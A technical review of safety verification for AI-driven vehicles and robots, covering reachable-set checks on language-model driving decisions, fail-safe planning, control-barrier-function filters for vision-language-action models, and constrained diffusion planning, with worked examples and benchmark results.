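Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, and the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 10 m before it starts braking and 33.3 m while braking, for a total of 43.3 m. If the leader may brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 m, so the follower needs a gap of 18.3 m. If the leader can brake at 6 m/s² at most, it needs 33.3 m to stop, and a gap of 10 m is enough.

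The stronger worst-case assumption requires the extra 8.3 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane at this speed could carry 4,800 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 3,100 at the longer one. But if the follower keeps only 10 m and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², they collide after about 2.1 seconds with a speed difference of 7.2 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on someone's judgement of how hard other cars might brake.

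### Computing where everyone could be

A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time. Sensors are never exact, so to compute a reachable set, a program starts from a set of possible present states and works out where every allowed steering and acceleration command could lead. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) notes that the exact set can be computed only in rare special cases. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one.

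*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) explains how to compute the reachable set of another vehicle. If a car can accelerate at up to a_max in any direction, after t seconds it is somewhere inside a circle of radius ½·a_max·t², centred on the point it would reach at constant velocity. For a car at 20 m/s with a limit of 10 m/s², the circle after one second has a radius of 5 m and is centred 20 m ahead of the car's starting point. After two seconds it has a radius of 20 m and is centred 40 m ahead, so the car could be anywhere from 20 to 60 m ahead.

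A second over-approximation assumes that the car follows its lane and stays below a maximum speed, which Orzechowski and colleagues set at 110% of the speed limit. If the limit is 20 m/s, the furthest point after two seconds falls from 60 m to about 44 m. As long as these assumptions hold, the car must be inside both sets, so the program needs to keep only their overlap. Its polygons cover each whole time interval, so that collisions between time steps are not missed.

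In these models, a car can move more freely than a real one can. This simplification makes the calculation fast enough, according to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a statement from the Technical University of Munich, where SanDRA's designers work.

Over-approximating other vehicles' reachable sets errs towards caution. Any path that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one, but the program may reject a safe action because its path touches the larger set.

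SanDRA also over-approximates the automated car's own reachable set, but here the error can lead it to accept an action that the car cannot carry out. It computes the states the car could reach without touching the predicted positions of others, and uses model checking, an automatic test of behaviour against a logical formula, to discard states that break the specification. If no states are left at some step before the horizon, no trajectory can carry out the action and SanDRA rejects it. But because SanDRA treats the car as a point with bounded acceleration, the real car might not be able to reach any of the states that are left. To prove that the action is possible, a planner has to find an actual trajectory inside the set. SanDRA can pass its sets to such a planner, but it can also skip this step and send the action straight to the controller.

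SanDRA also protects against collisions more strongly than against traffic-rule violations. To prevent collisions, it uses set-based prediction, which covers everything other vehicles are assumed able to do, but it checks the rules using only those vehicles' most likely trajectories.

### A junction with no legal option

In one German urban scene, the car approached a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s while already slowing down, and the user's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked three pairs:

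1. accelerate and move right
2. keep speed and move right
3. decelerate and stay in lane.

The program checked 2.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. For the first pair, the reachable set was very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, because the predicted position of the car in front covered what remained of it. The second pair also failed. The third passed, even when checked against every position that other vehicles could reach.

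It failed once the program added the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance by braking smoothly, and the rule against abrupt braking didn't allow it to brake harder. The car used its fail-safe plan and braked to a standstill. In SanDRA's version of the braking rule, a fail-safe plan counts as a good reason to brake.

The horizon matters a great deal here. A program that looked only two seconds ahead would have accepted the first pair.

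### The plan held in reserve

SanDRA computes its fail-safe plan in parallel with the check. The plan ends in what Lin and colleagues call an invariably safe state, which serves the same purpose as the predictive filter's terminal safe set. Standing still is often such a state, but not in the middle of a junction. On a motorway, the car can instead follow the vehicle ahead using a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct. The car can also use the fail-safe plan if it loses its connection to the language model or the model answers too late.

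Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, developed the procedure for switching between plans with a conventional planner. Koschi, who worked on the study, includes it in his dissertation. It works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory several seconds long. The program checks only a short first part against every legal movement of other road users.
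2. The program looks for a fail-safe trajectory that starts where this part ends and brings the car to a standstill in a safe area.
3. If it finds one in time, the car drives the first part, and the planner proposes its next trajectory.
4. If the check fails, the car continues with its last verified plan, including the fail-safe trajectory if necessary, until a new proposal passes.

As in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, the old plan remains safe, here because the earlier prediction covered everything other road users could legally do.

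### How the language models drove

Lin and colleagues first tested single decisions in 800 scenes from MONA, a collection of recorded urban traffic. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals passed the check in 99.8% of scenes. The first proposal passed less often, at 92% for deceleration and 74% for a move to the right. After fine-tuning on motorway recordings, GPT-4o and Qwen3, a much smaller model that runs on a local computer, both passed with their first proposal more than 99% of the time.

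These figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The program used the paths that other vehicles went on to take, so it did not have to allow for a worst case. Lin and colleagues left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded drivers had broken them. The standard horizon was one second (25 steps of 0.04 seconds), but at the German junction the dangerous move failed only after 2.4 seconds. Extending the horizon to two seconds did not lower the share of safe proposals, but the shorter horizons often left too little time to complete a lane change, which may have hidden the effect.

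GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to make a decision, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 111 m. Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible pairs took longer than checking three, but less time than the language model needed to answer. A program could therefore find every safe action without a language model, which contributes by choosing among them. Both models are now old, so these results are dated as a measure of language models' speed and judgement, but the safety guarantee does not depend on how fast or how well the model chooses.

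In a second test, run in the motorway simulator highway-env, each decision affected what happened next. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that uses stored examples of past driving. The comparison covered three settings: four lanes with lighter traffic, four lanes with dense traffic and five lanes with dense traffic. Each setting had ten starting situations, and each situation was run three times, for six seconds (30 steps) per run. The last three columns of the table show the results for the dense four-lane setting.

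| System | Runs without a collision, of 90 | Steps without a collision or broken rule, of 30 | Distance in completed runs (m) | Share of steps in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 | 8.0 | 94.8 | – |
| SanDRA, likely prediction | 72 | 10.9 | 93.7 | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely prediction and traffic rules | 89 | 19.9 | 68.4 | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 90 | 14.1 | 88.6 | 7.4% |
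| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 90 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 26.9% |

Lin and colleagues describe every version of SanDRA as comparable to DiLu or better, but in lighter traffic the version with likely prediction and no rules completed 25 of 30 runs, while DiLu completed 28. SanDRA had no collisions in 180 runs with set-based prediction. This fits the guarantee, but the simulated drivers followed an ordinary car-following model and were not trying to cause a crash. The simulator also has no emergency manoeuvre, so a harder-braking version of its "slower" action replaced the fail-safe plan.

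In dense four-lane traffic, DiLu kept a safe distance for an average of 12.1 steps, compared with 27.7 for SanDRA with set-based prediction and traffic rules. SanDRA's gain on the braking rule is harder to interpret because fail-safe braking counts as justified by definition, and DiLu has no fail-safe action that could justify its abrupt braking.

### Replaying real traffic

Pek and colleagues ran the verification program with three planners on recordings from a BMW 7 Series. One scene was a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane, and another was a pedestrian crossing the road while looking at his phone. One planner ignored all other road users, to imitate a learning system that has not yet learned to avoid collisions.

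The car executed only safe trajectories with all three planners. With the planner that ignored other people, it braked at up to 6 m/s² before the junction and then waited there for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that took other people into account. The computation took 177 milliseconds on average.

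These recorded road users behaved as real people do, but they could not react to the automated car. SanDRA's simulated drivers could, but their behaviour was artificial. Neither study can give an accident rate. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* demonstrates the fail-safe method on an actual vehicle.

### Timid cars and drivers who break the rules

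A car that allows for everything other vehicles might do may be unable to make progress. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, tested this in a simulation where an automated car travelling at 10 m/s came up behind a vehicle moving at 1 m/s in the next lane. The slow vehicle might change lanes, so its reachable set covered both lanes within a few seconds. In 100 trials, a planner that had to avoid the whole set with one trajectory never overtook. Da's planner, which always overtook, prepared a separate response to each thing the slow vehicle might do, and each response had to be safe only if the vehicle did that thing.

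Another solution is to use traffic rules. Koschi's prediction starts with every physically possible movement and removes the illegal ones. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the fast car needs a gap of about 13.3 m to stop safely behind the slow one. While the gap is larger than this, the fast car can keep going, because it could still brake if the slow vehicle pulled out. Once the gap is smaller, the slow vehicle would be cutting in illegally if it pulled out, so the prediction can exclude that movement. Verifying a short stretch plus a fail-safe plan should therefore allow the fast car to overtake.

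Da objects that existing methods cover only a few simple rules and that real traffic law is much harder to formalise. Missing rules can make the car too cautious, but they don't make it less safe. The program removes only movements that it knows to be illegal, so each missing rule leaves the predicted set larger. Da also concedes that his planner needs working sensors to choose a response. If the sensors fail after the car has made its plan, the car needs a single trajectory that avoids every reachable set. A fail-safe trajectory is designed to do this for all legal behaviour.

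In SanDRA's simulations, set-based prediction alone shortened the distance travelled by 2% to 16% compared with DiLu. Adding the traffic rules raised the loss to between 26% and 29%, so the rules reduced the distance more than the prediction did. Much of this loss arose because most starting positions were too close to the car ahead, which forced SanDRA to begin with emergency braking. In TUM's statement on the 2020 study, Althoff said that the safety module caused no loss of driving performance. SanDRA's results suggest that this depends on the traffic and on which rules the car has to follow.

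Caution also slows the car where its view is blocked. Orzechowski and colleagues assume a hidden vehicle at the relevant edges of the visible area, travelling at any speed up to 110% of the limit. At a simulated T-junction where a container blocked the view, their car had to slow from 9 m/s to about 2.4 m/s before it could merge. Without this assumption, the car detected an approaching vehicle too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted.

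All of this pruning relies on other people obeying the law. Pek and colleagues guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as others behave legally. Someone who runs a red light can still hit it. Koschi explains that allowing for every possible violation is impractical because any oncoming driver could swerve, so the car could never pass one on a two-lane road.

Koschi's program therefore adapts its prediction when a road user breaks a rule. This helps the car plan for what that person does next, but its existing fail-safe plan assumed that they would obey the rule. If the violation begins close to the car, there may be no safe option left.

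The pedestrian with the phone was crossing illegally. Because he was not paying attention, Pek and colleagues had relaxed the assumption that he would cross legally, so the car already had a fail-safe trajectory that kept it behind him. When he stepped out, the planner's next three proposals failed the check and the car slowed down. If Pek and colleagues had kept the assumption, his path would have been outside the predicted set and the safety guarantee would not have covered him.

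## A barrier-function layer on robot vision-language-action models

SanDRA works from scene data that includes every car's position and speed, but a robot arm at a kitchen table may have only camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns the images and instruction directly into movements, setting how fast the gripper should travel and rotate and whether it should open or close. Such models can follow many different instructions, but nothing in them prevents the arm from knocking over a bottle on the way to the bowl.

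In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a safety layer between the model and the robot. Their system, AEGIS, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its movements with a control barrier function, which is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the robot may approach the set's edge. The alternative, retraining the model with a penalty for collisions, requires costly robot data and, as Hu and colleagues point out, typically makes safety a soft constraint.

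### From camera images to an ellipsoid

A safety filter needs the obstacle's position and shape as numbers. AEGIS computes them in four steps:

1. A general vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
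3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The program merges the views from two cameras, discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, stands for the gripper.

AEGIS needs the naming step because the robot has to touch the bowl to pick it up. A purely geometric filter would treat the bowl as an obstacle and block the task.

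### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Suppose the gripper moves straight towards a wall, and let h be the distance left. The barrier condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. The distance shrinks at the gripper's speed, so the speed may not exceed α times the distance left. At 0.2 m with α = 1 per second, the limit is 0.2 m/s. Halving α halves the limit to 0.1 m/s, so a smaller α makes the robot slow down earlier.

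The condition ensures that the gripper never hits the wall. The product h·e^(αt) changes at the rate (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), which stays positive if the gripper starts away from the wall. With α = 1, a gripper that starts 20 cm from the wall and always approaches as fast as the condition allows is 7.4 cm away after one second and 2.7 cm away after two.

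The argument also works for other systems if, in every state of the set, some available input satisfies the condition. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, make this requirement part of the definition and note that such a function is not trivial to find. A neural network can represent h, but then someone has to verify the network.

The filter looks for the permitted input closest to the policy's proposal, u_nom. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, it solves this problem:

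- minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²
- subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, and the gradient ∇h converts this into the rate of change of h. For a given state, the constraint is linear in u. A quadratic objective with linear constraints makes a quadratic programme, which computers solve quickly. With a single constraint, the answer has a closed form. Write the constraint as a·u ≥ b, with a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −αh(x) − ∇h(x)·f(x). Then

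u* = u_nom + a · max(0, b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖².

If the proposal already meets the constraint, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the filter moves the proposal along a, just far enough to meet the constraint.

Suppose the gripper is 0.2 m from the wall, α is 1, and the policy proposes moving at 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. Then a = (−1, 0) and b = −0.2. The proposal gives a·u_nom = −0.5, which is 0.3 below b, so the correction reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 0.3 m/s.

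AEGIS defines h for two ellipsoids instead of a flat wall. It places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid, and h is the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. The program keeps tilting the plane to make h as large as possible. A badly tilted plane understates the gap, so the robot moves more cautiously but no less safely.

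The barrier-function layer checks a single inequality at each step, unlike the predictive filter. The correction took 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the time the vision-language-action model needed.

### What sampling and motors do to the proof

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the movement at every instant, but a real controller holds each command until it sends the next. If it holds each command for T seconds, a gripper moving at the speed limit travels αhT before the next correction, leaving a margin of (1 − αT)h. This margin stays non-negative only if αT is at most 1.

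AEGIS uses α = 10 in simulation and sends 20 commands a second, so αT is 0.5 and the gripper can close at most half the remaining distance per step. With α = 30, a gripper 2 cm from the wall could move at 0.6 m/s and would end the step 1 cm past the surface. For a curved obstacle, the direction of the correction also changes during the step, so αT ≤ 1 alone is not enough. Some filters use a discrete-time condition, which requires h at the next step to be at least (1 − γ) times its current value. Garg and colleagues warn that this may still allow a violation between steps.

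Motor limits cause a different problem, because an arm with mass cannot change speed instantly. To follow the limit v = αh exactly, the arm has to brake at αv. With α = 10, the limit at 0.2 m is 2 m/s, and following it takes 20 m/s² of braking. If the motors can supply only 5 m/s², the arm needs 0.4 m to stop and hits the wall. With α = 5, the limit at 0.2 m is 1 m/s and the required braking is 5 m/s², which the motors can supply. The designer therefore has to choose α to suit the motors.

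In other cases, no choice of α is enough. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that safety constraints can conflict with actuator limits, leaving the quadratic programme without a solution. They give tests that identify these conflicts in advance for linear systems. Designers therefore build h around a safe set inside the allowed set, as *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) describes.

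AEGIS avoids the conflict by assuming that the gripper reaches any commanded velocity immediately. Under that assumption, stopping always satisfies the condition if the obstacle is stationary, but may not if it moves. For example, if an obstacle 0.2 m away approaches at 0.3 m/s and α is 1, the gripper has to retreat at at least 0.1 m/s.

Disturbances also weaken the result. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a disturbed system stays in a relaxed version of the safe set. In the wall example, an error of up to d in the gripper's speed lets h fall towards −d/α. For an error of 1 cm/s, that is 1 cm past the surface with α = 1 and 1 mm with α = 10. A larger α therefore reduces the effect of disturbances but requires faster sampling and stronger motors.

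### The SafeLIBERO results

LIBERO is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which objects rarely get in the way. Hu and colleagues made SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 of these tasks, which fall into four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the path. Each task has 50 episodes at each level, for a total of 1,600. An episode ends after 300 steps, or 550 for Long tasks. A collision does not end it, so an episode can count as a success even if the robot hit something.

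The unprotected model was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. With its full range of movements, it avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%. AEGIS raised these figures to 68.9% and 67.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to fewer collisions, because the unprotected robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target.

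When the gripper could travel but not rotate, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes, compared with 18.7% for the unprotected model, and completed 68.1% of tasks, compared with 50.9%. The gain in task success is larger here partly because the restriction lowered the unprotected model's score.

On the Long tasks with full movement, the layer raised collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can leave the gripper at a height that rarely occurs in the model's training data, and the model may then behave erratically.

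Hu and colleagues report collision avoidance (68.9%) and task success (67.5%) separately, so the share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions could be anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%.

They also ran two tasks on a physical arm, where the unprotected model hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them. They show these runs in a video but give no success rates.

### Applying the barrier during generation

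AEGIS corrects one movement at a time, without accounting for where that movement leads. If the policy steers the gripper straight at an obstacle, the filter slows the gripper to a stop in front of the obstacle and does not steer it around. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such resting points, which the filter itself creates. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, two cars approaching an intersection under a standard barrier filter both stopped and never crossed. With a barrier function based on the cars' predicted paths, one slowed down and the other sped up.

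AEGIS's settings also make corrections come late. A command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 m/s, and with α = 10, the layer doesn't start correcting a gripper heading straight for an obstacle at that speed until 2 cm are left.

English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the model's plan while the model is still generating it. π0.5 produces ten future movements at once by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a plan in ten small steps, much as a diffusion planner does. After each step, their program calculates where the unfinished plan would take the gripper and checks the discrete-time barrier condition at all ten points. If any point fails, the program makes the smallest change to the whole plan that fixes the failure. The model then continues from the repaired plan,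 so its later steps can adapt to the change.

The program uses γ = 0.9, which lets the gripper use up 90% of its remaining clearance in a single step. This barely limits how fast the gripper can approach an obstacle, so the early avoidance must come mainly from the half-second lookahead.

English and colleagues report 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success on SafeLIBERO, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. They describe these as relative gains of 6.3% and 19.8%, which equal 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points. On the Long tasks, success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%.

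The conditions differed, however. English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS located obstacles with cameras. The AEGIS figures English and colleagues report match those that Hu and colleagues obtained without rotation. Some of English and colleagues' episodes also ran longer than AEGIS's limits allowed, with averages of 484 steps on one Object task and 581 on one Long task. Extra time gives a robot more chances to finish, so part of the 13.5 points may be unrelated to where the correction takes place.

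### Moving obstacles

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Your Model Already Knows* that filters like AEGIS identify obstacles only once, at the start of the movement, because a vision-language model is too slow to run during it. If someone then moves a bottle, the filter still keeps the robot away from the bottle's old position. Their system, KNOWS, instead identifies the object the robot is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle.

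KNOWS identifies the object the robot is about to approach from the vision-language-action model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the output. One of the many attention heads in π0.5 reliably concentrates on that object. KNOWS adds up this head's weights over recent steps and picks the object with the most attention relative to its size. If no object has a clear lead, KNOWS treats the whole scene as obstacles.

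Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The full safety system, including object tracking and the quadratic programme, takes 49.3 milliseconds on average. The robot needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, so slower steps will probably miss the deadline.

Park and colleagues added a Level III to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. They compared KNOWS with a filter that was given the true obstacle but did not update its position after the start. Collisions occurred in 26.9% of episodes with KNOWS, compared with 70.8% with the fixed filter and 76.3% with the unprotected model. The robot completed the task without a collision in 55.8% of episodes with KNOWS and 25.5% with the fixed filter.

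KNOWS offers a weaker guarantee than AEGIS. Park and colleagues simplified the separating-plane condition and call the result a practical safety margin instead of a certificate. Their constraint also has no term for the obstacle's speed, so it updates the obstacle's position at each step but does not anticipate its next position. If the quadratic programme has no solution, the robot stops, which does not help when an obstacle is moving towards it.

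The table compares results for stationary obstacles. The figures from Park and colleagues are averages over the four task groups and both levels.

| System | Source of obstacle data | Collision-free episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unprotected (Hu and colleagues) | – | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| AEGIS, full movement | Cameras | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| AEGIS, no rotation | Cameras | 77.9% | 68.1% |
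| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | Simulator | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| π0.5 unprotected (Park and colleagues) | – | 17.7% | 56.4% |
| Fixed filter (Park and colleagues) | True obstacle at the start | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| KNOWS | Cameras | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Hu's and Park's teams reported similar results for the unprotected model, which suggests that they tested under similar conditions. On that basis, KNOWS and AEGIS with full movement perform about equally well when nothing moves. Constrained flow matching scored higher, but it had the simulator's obstacle data and more time, so it is not necessarily the better method.

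### Training with the constraint in place

If a model is trained without a filter and then run with one, the filter changes some of its movements and takes the robot into situations for which the model has few training examples. This mismatch between training and inference reduced AEGIS's success rate on the Long tasks.

*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constraint layer in both training and inference. At each step of flow matching, the layer follows the model's proposed change in a straight line and, if the line crosses a limit, shortens the change so that it ends at the limit. For example, if a joint is at 0.8 radians with a limit of 1, and the model proposes adding 0.5 to it and 0.3 to another joint, the layer multiplies both changes by 0.4, giving 0.2 and 0.12. Projection would have given 0.2 and 0.3, which is closer to the proposal but changes its direction.

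If the permitted set is convex and the starting point is within the limits, every later point is too. The layer is differentiable, so training can account for how a change in the proposal would change the shortened result. Pushing harder against a limit doesn't help the model, but it can learn to turn and move along the limit.

Ma and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated two-armed robot with limits on joint position and speed. Every training example respected the limits, yet π0.5 without the layer met the position limits in only 51.4% of steps. With the layer, it met all limits in every step. Simpler methods that correct the model only during use did too, so task success is the more informative way to compare the methods.

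With limits on both position and speed, π0.5 completed 75.25% of tasks without constraints, 76.25% with projection, 76.75% with clipping and 81.5% with ActSafeGuard. The simpler methods did not lower π0.5's average success rate, despite the mismatch. For another model, Fast-WAM, projection lowered success from 83.25% to about 76%, while ActSafeGuard kept it at 82% or more. With 100 episodes per task, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

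In another test, the researchers kept the layer in training but blocked its gradients, so the model could not learn how the shortening depended on its proposal. Success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%, far below the 90% achieved by clipping the movements of a model trained without the layer. On an easier task with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%.

These results cannot be ranked against those from SafeLIBERO, because the constraints apply to the robot's joints, not to obstacles. ActSafeGuard limits the same numbers that the model outputs, so it can check them exactly and reach 100%. The limits come mostly from the range of movements in the training examples, and exceeding them is not necessarily dangerous.

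### Collisions outside the proof

AEGIS had collisions in 31% of episodes with full movement, despite its safety theorem. The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle only if the two ellipsoids actually enclose them. It covers one gripper and the one obstacle that the vision-language model names. It does not cover other objects or the robot's forearm and elbow, which can hit something while the gripper keeps its distance.

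The system's processing can also break the theorem's assumption. Discarding the outermost 20% of points removes stray measurements, but it can also remove parts of the obstacle. A thin rod 30 cm long, evenly covered with points, would lose 3 cm at each end. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering can underestimate an obstacle's size. They also show that h stays positive as the robot passes an obstacle. But the program computes h from the same ellipsoids, so h can stay positive during a real collision.

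They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, but the other studies suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. Park and colleagues' fixed filter knew the true obstacle, yet collisions occurred in 20.8% of episodes with stationary obstacles, about two thirds of AEGIS's rate. English and colleagues had the simulator's exact positions and still had collisions in 17.2% of episodes. Both groups leave the rest of the arm out of their models, and English and colleagues represent every obstacle as a sphere. Park and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds for the physical arm only to the extent that the low-level controller follows its commands accurately.

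The filter also doesn't cover contact that the task requires. The robot has to touch the bowl, so the filter leaves the bowl out, and nothing limits how hard the gripper squeezes or pushes it. In a survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find that formal guarantees are weak for long tasks with a lot of contact.

Designers can account for some perception errors in the proof. Garg and colleagues describe a small drone that had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a barrier. With an ordinary barrier filter, it slowed as it approached but still crashed, because its position estimate was slightly wrong. They then required each command to be safe for every position consistent with the estimate, and the drone did not hit the barrier.

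This approach needs a known limit on the error. Engineers can measure how far off a depth camera typically is and enlarge the ellipsoid to match, but enlarging it can't compensate for a vision-language model that names the wrong object. KNOWS doesn't have to name obstacles, but if it misidentifies the object the robot is reaching for, it removes protection from the wrong object.

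## Constraints inside a diffusion planner: DiRecT

English and colleagues used a flow-matching model to generate a robot's plan in ten steps, and repaired the plan after each one. A diffusion planner also builds a whole trajectory gradually, by removing noise. Its unfinished plans are partly random, so designers have to decide what it means for them to obey a limit. In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue that the limit should apply only to the finished plan. Their method allows the noisy versions to break the limit while steering them towards a plan that meets it.

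### From noise to a plan

A diffusion planner learns from example trajectories. During training, a program mixes each clean trajectory x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

As t goes from 0 to 1, αₜ falls from about 1 to about 0 and σₜ rises from about 0 to 1, so noise gradually replaces the trajectory. The network learns to estimate the clean trajectory from the noisy one.

To make a plan, the planner starts with pure noise and gradually removes it. At each step it estimates the clean trajectory, moves the sample part of the way towards that estimate, and usually adds a little fresh noise. In Giaretta and colleagues' maze test, a plan had 384 time steps with six numbers each, for position, velocity and force in two directions. The planner turned 2,304 random numbers into a route in 32 denoising steps.

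The estimate of the clean trajectory comes from Tweedie's formula:

x̂₀ = (xₜ + σₜ²s(xₜ))/αₜ

Here s is the score, the direction in which the noisy sample would become more probable. The network learns to approximate this score. The result approximates the average of the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy sample. While the noise still hides whether a plan goes left or right around a pillar, this average may run through the pillar. As the noise fades, the sample settles on one side. A different random start may lead to the other side, so the planner can produce both routes.

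Training only on safe examples makes safe plans more likely, but no step in this process checks a plan against a limit. The network approximates the distribution of the examples, and one misplaced position out of 384 can make the plan hit an obstacle. Ma and colleagues saw the same weakness in how π0.5 handles joint limits.

Obstacles that appear after training are harder to handle. In Giaretta and colleagues' robot-arm test, human demonstrators had steered the arm around six pillars. The researchers then enlarged one pillar and closed off two regions at the sides. The unconstrained planner still reached its target in 96% of runs, but it satisfied all the constraints in only 6%.

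### Three places to put the constraint

Gradient guidance adds a penalty for violations and, at each denoising step, shifts the sample in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. This is a soft constraint, and its strength is hard to set. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) tried three strengths on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block while avoiding obstacles. With ten denoising steps, the robot violated the constraint in 66% of episodes at the weakest setting, 6% at ten times that strength and 52% at a hundred times. Strong guidance can push a sample away from the network's training data.

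Projected diffusion, which Christopher, Baek and Fioretto proposed in 2024, treats the limit as a hard constraint on every noisy version of the sample. After each denoising step, a solver moves the sample to the nearest point in the permitted set.

A noisy version of a good plan often breaks the limit. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall, and a good plan has a waypoint 2 m from it. At a noise level where α is 0.6 and σ is 0.8, the noisy versions of this waypoint have a mean of 1.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.8 m. About 40% of them are closer than 1 m, and projection would move all of these to exactly 1 m. The network was not trained on noisy waypoints clustered at one value, so its next estimate is likely to be worse.

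Checking the noisy version can also miss a bad plan. A waypoint 0.5 m from the wall breaks the limit, but about 19% of its noisy versions are more than 1 m away.

SafeDiffuser (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the constraints during the early denoising steps. It applies a barrier condition to the noisy samples, which may start outside the permitted set but must enter it by the end. Giaretta and colleagues object that this still restricts the noisy samples and that balancing early freedom against final safety can take careful tuning.

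### One step of DiRecT

DiRecT applies the constraint to the network's estimate of the clean plan. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. The planner denoises the sample by one step as usual, which gives a noisy sample X̄.
2. The network predicts the clean trajectory X̃ from X̄.
3. A solver finds the trajectory X̂ in the permitted set S that minimises

   λC(X̂) + (α²/(2g²Δt))·‖X̂ − X̃‖².

4. The planner shifts the noisy sample to X̄ + α(X̂ − X̃) and starts the next step from there.

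After the last step, the planner returns X̂ itself.

C is an optional soft cost, such as the length of the path, and λ is its weight. The second term keeps the solution close to the network's prediction. The g²Δt in that term's weight is the variance of the fresh noise in that step. With the noise schedule from the maze tests, the second term's weight grows more than tenfold between the middle of the process and the third-to-last step. The soft cost therefore has most of its influence early on, while later corrections stay closer to the network's prediction. If there is no soft cost, the second term's weight makes no difference and the solver projects the prediction onto S.

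In the wall example, suppose the noisy waypoint is at 0.3 m and the network predicts a clean waypoint at 0.7 m. The nearest permitted value is 1 m, so the clean waypoint must move 0.3 m. The noisy sample contains the clean plan multiplied by 0.6, so the planner shifts the noisy waypoint by 0.18 m, to 0.48 m. Projecting the noisy sample directly would have moved the waypoint 0.7 m, to 1 m.

Giaretta and colleagues derive this procedure from a control problem. They imagine pushing the sample with a force u throughout the denoising and look for the force that minimises the expected value of

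λC(X₀) + ½∫‖u‖²dt

while ensuring that the final sample X₀ is in S. The integral's expected value equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered process and the original one. The ideal solution therefore changes the model as little as possible, which is also the aim of conditioning on a constraint.
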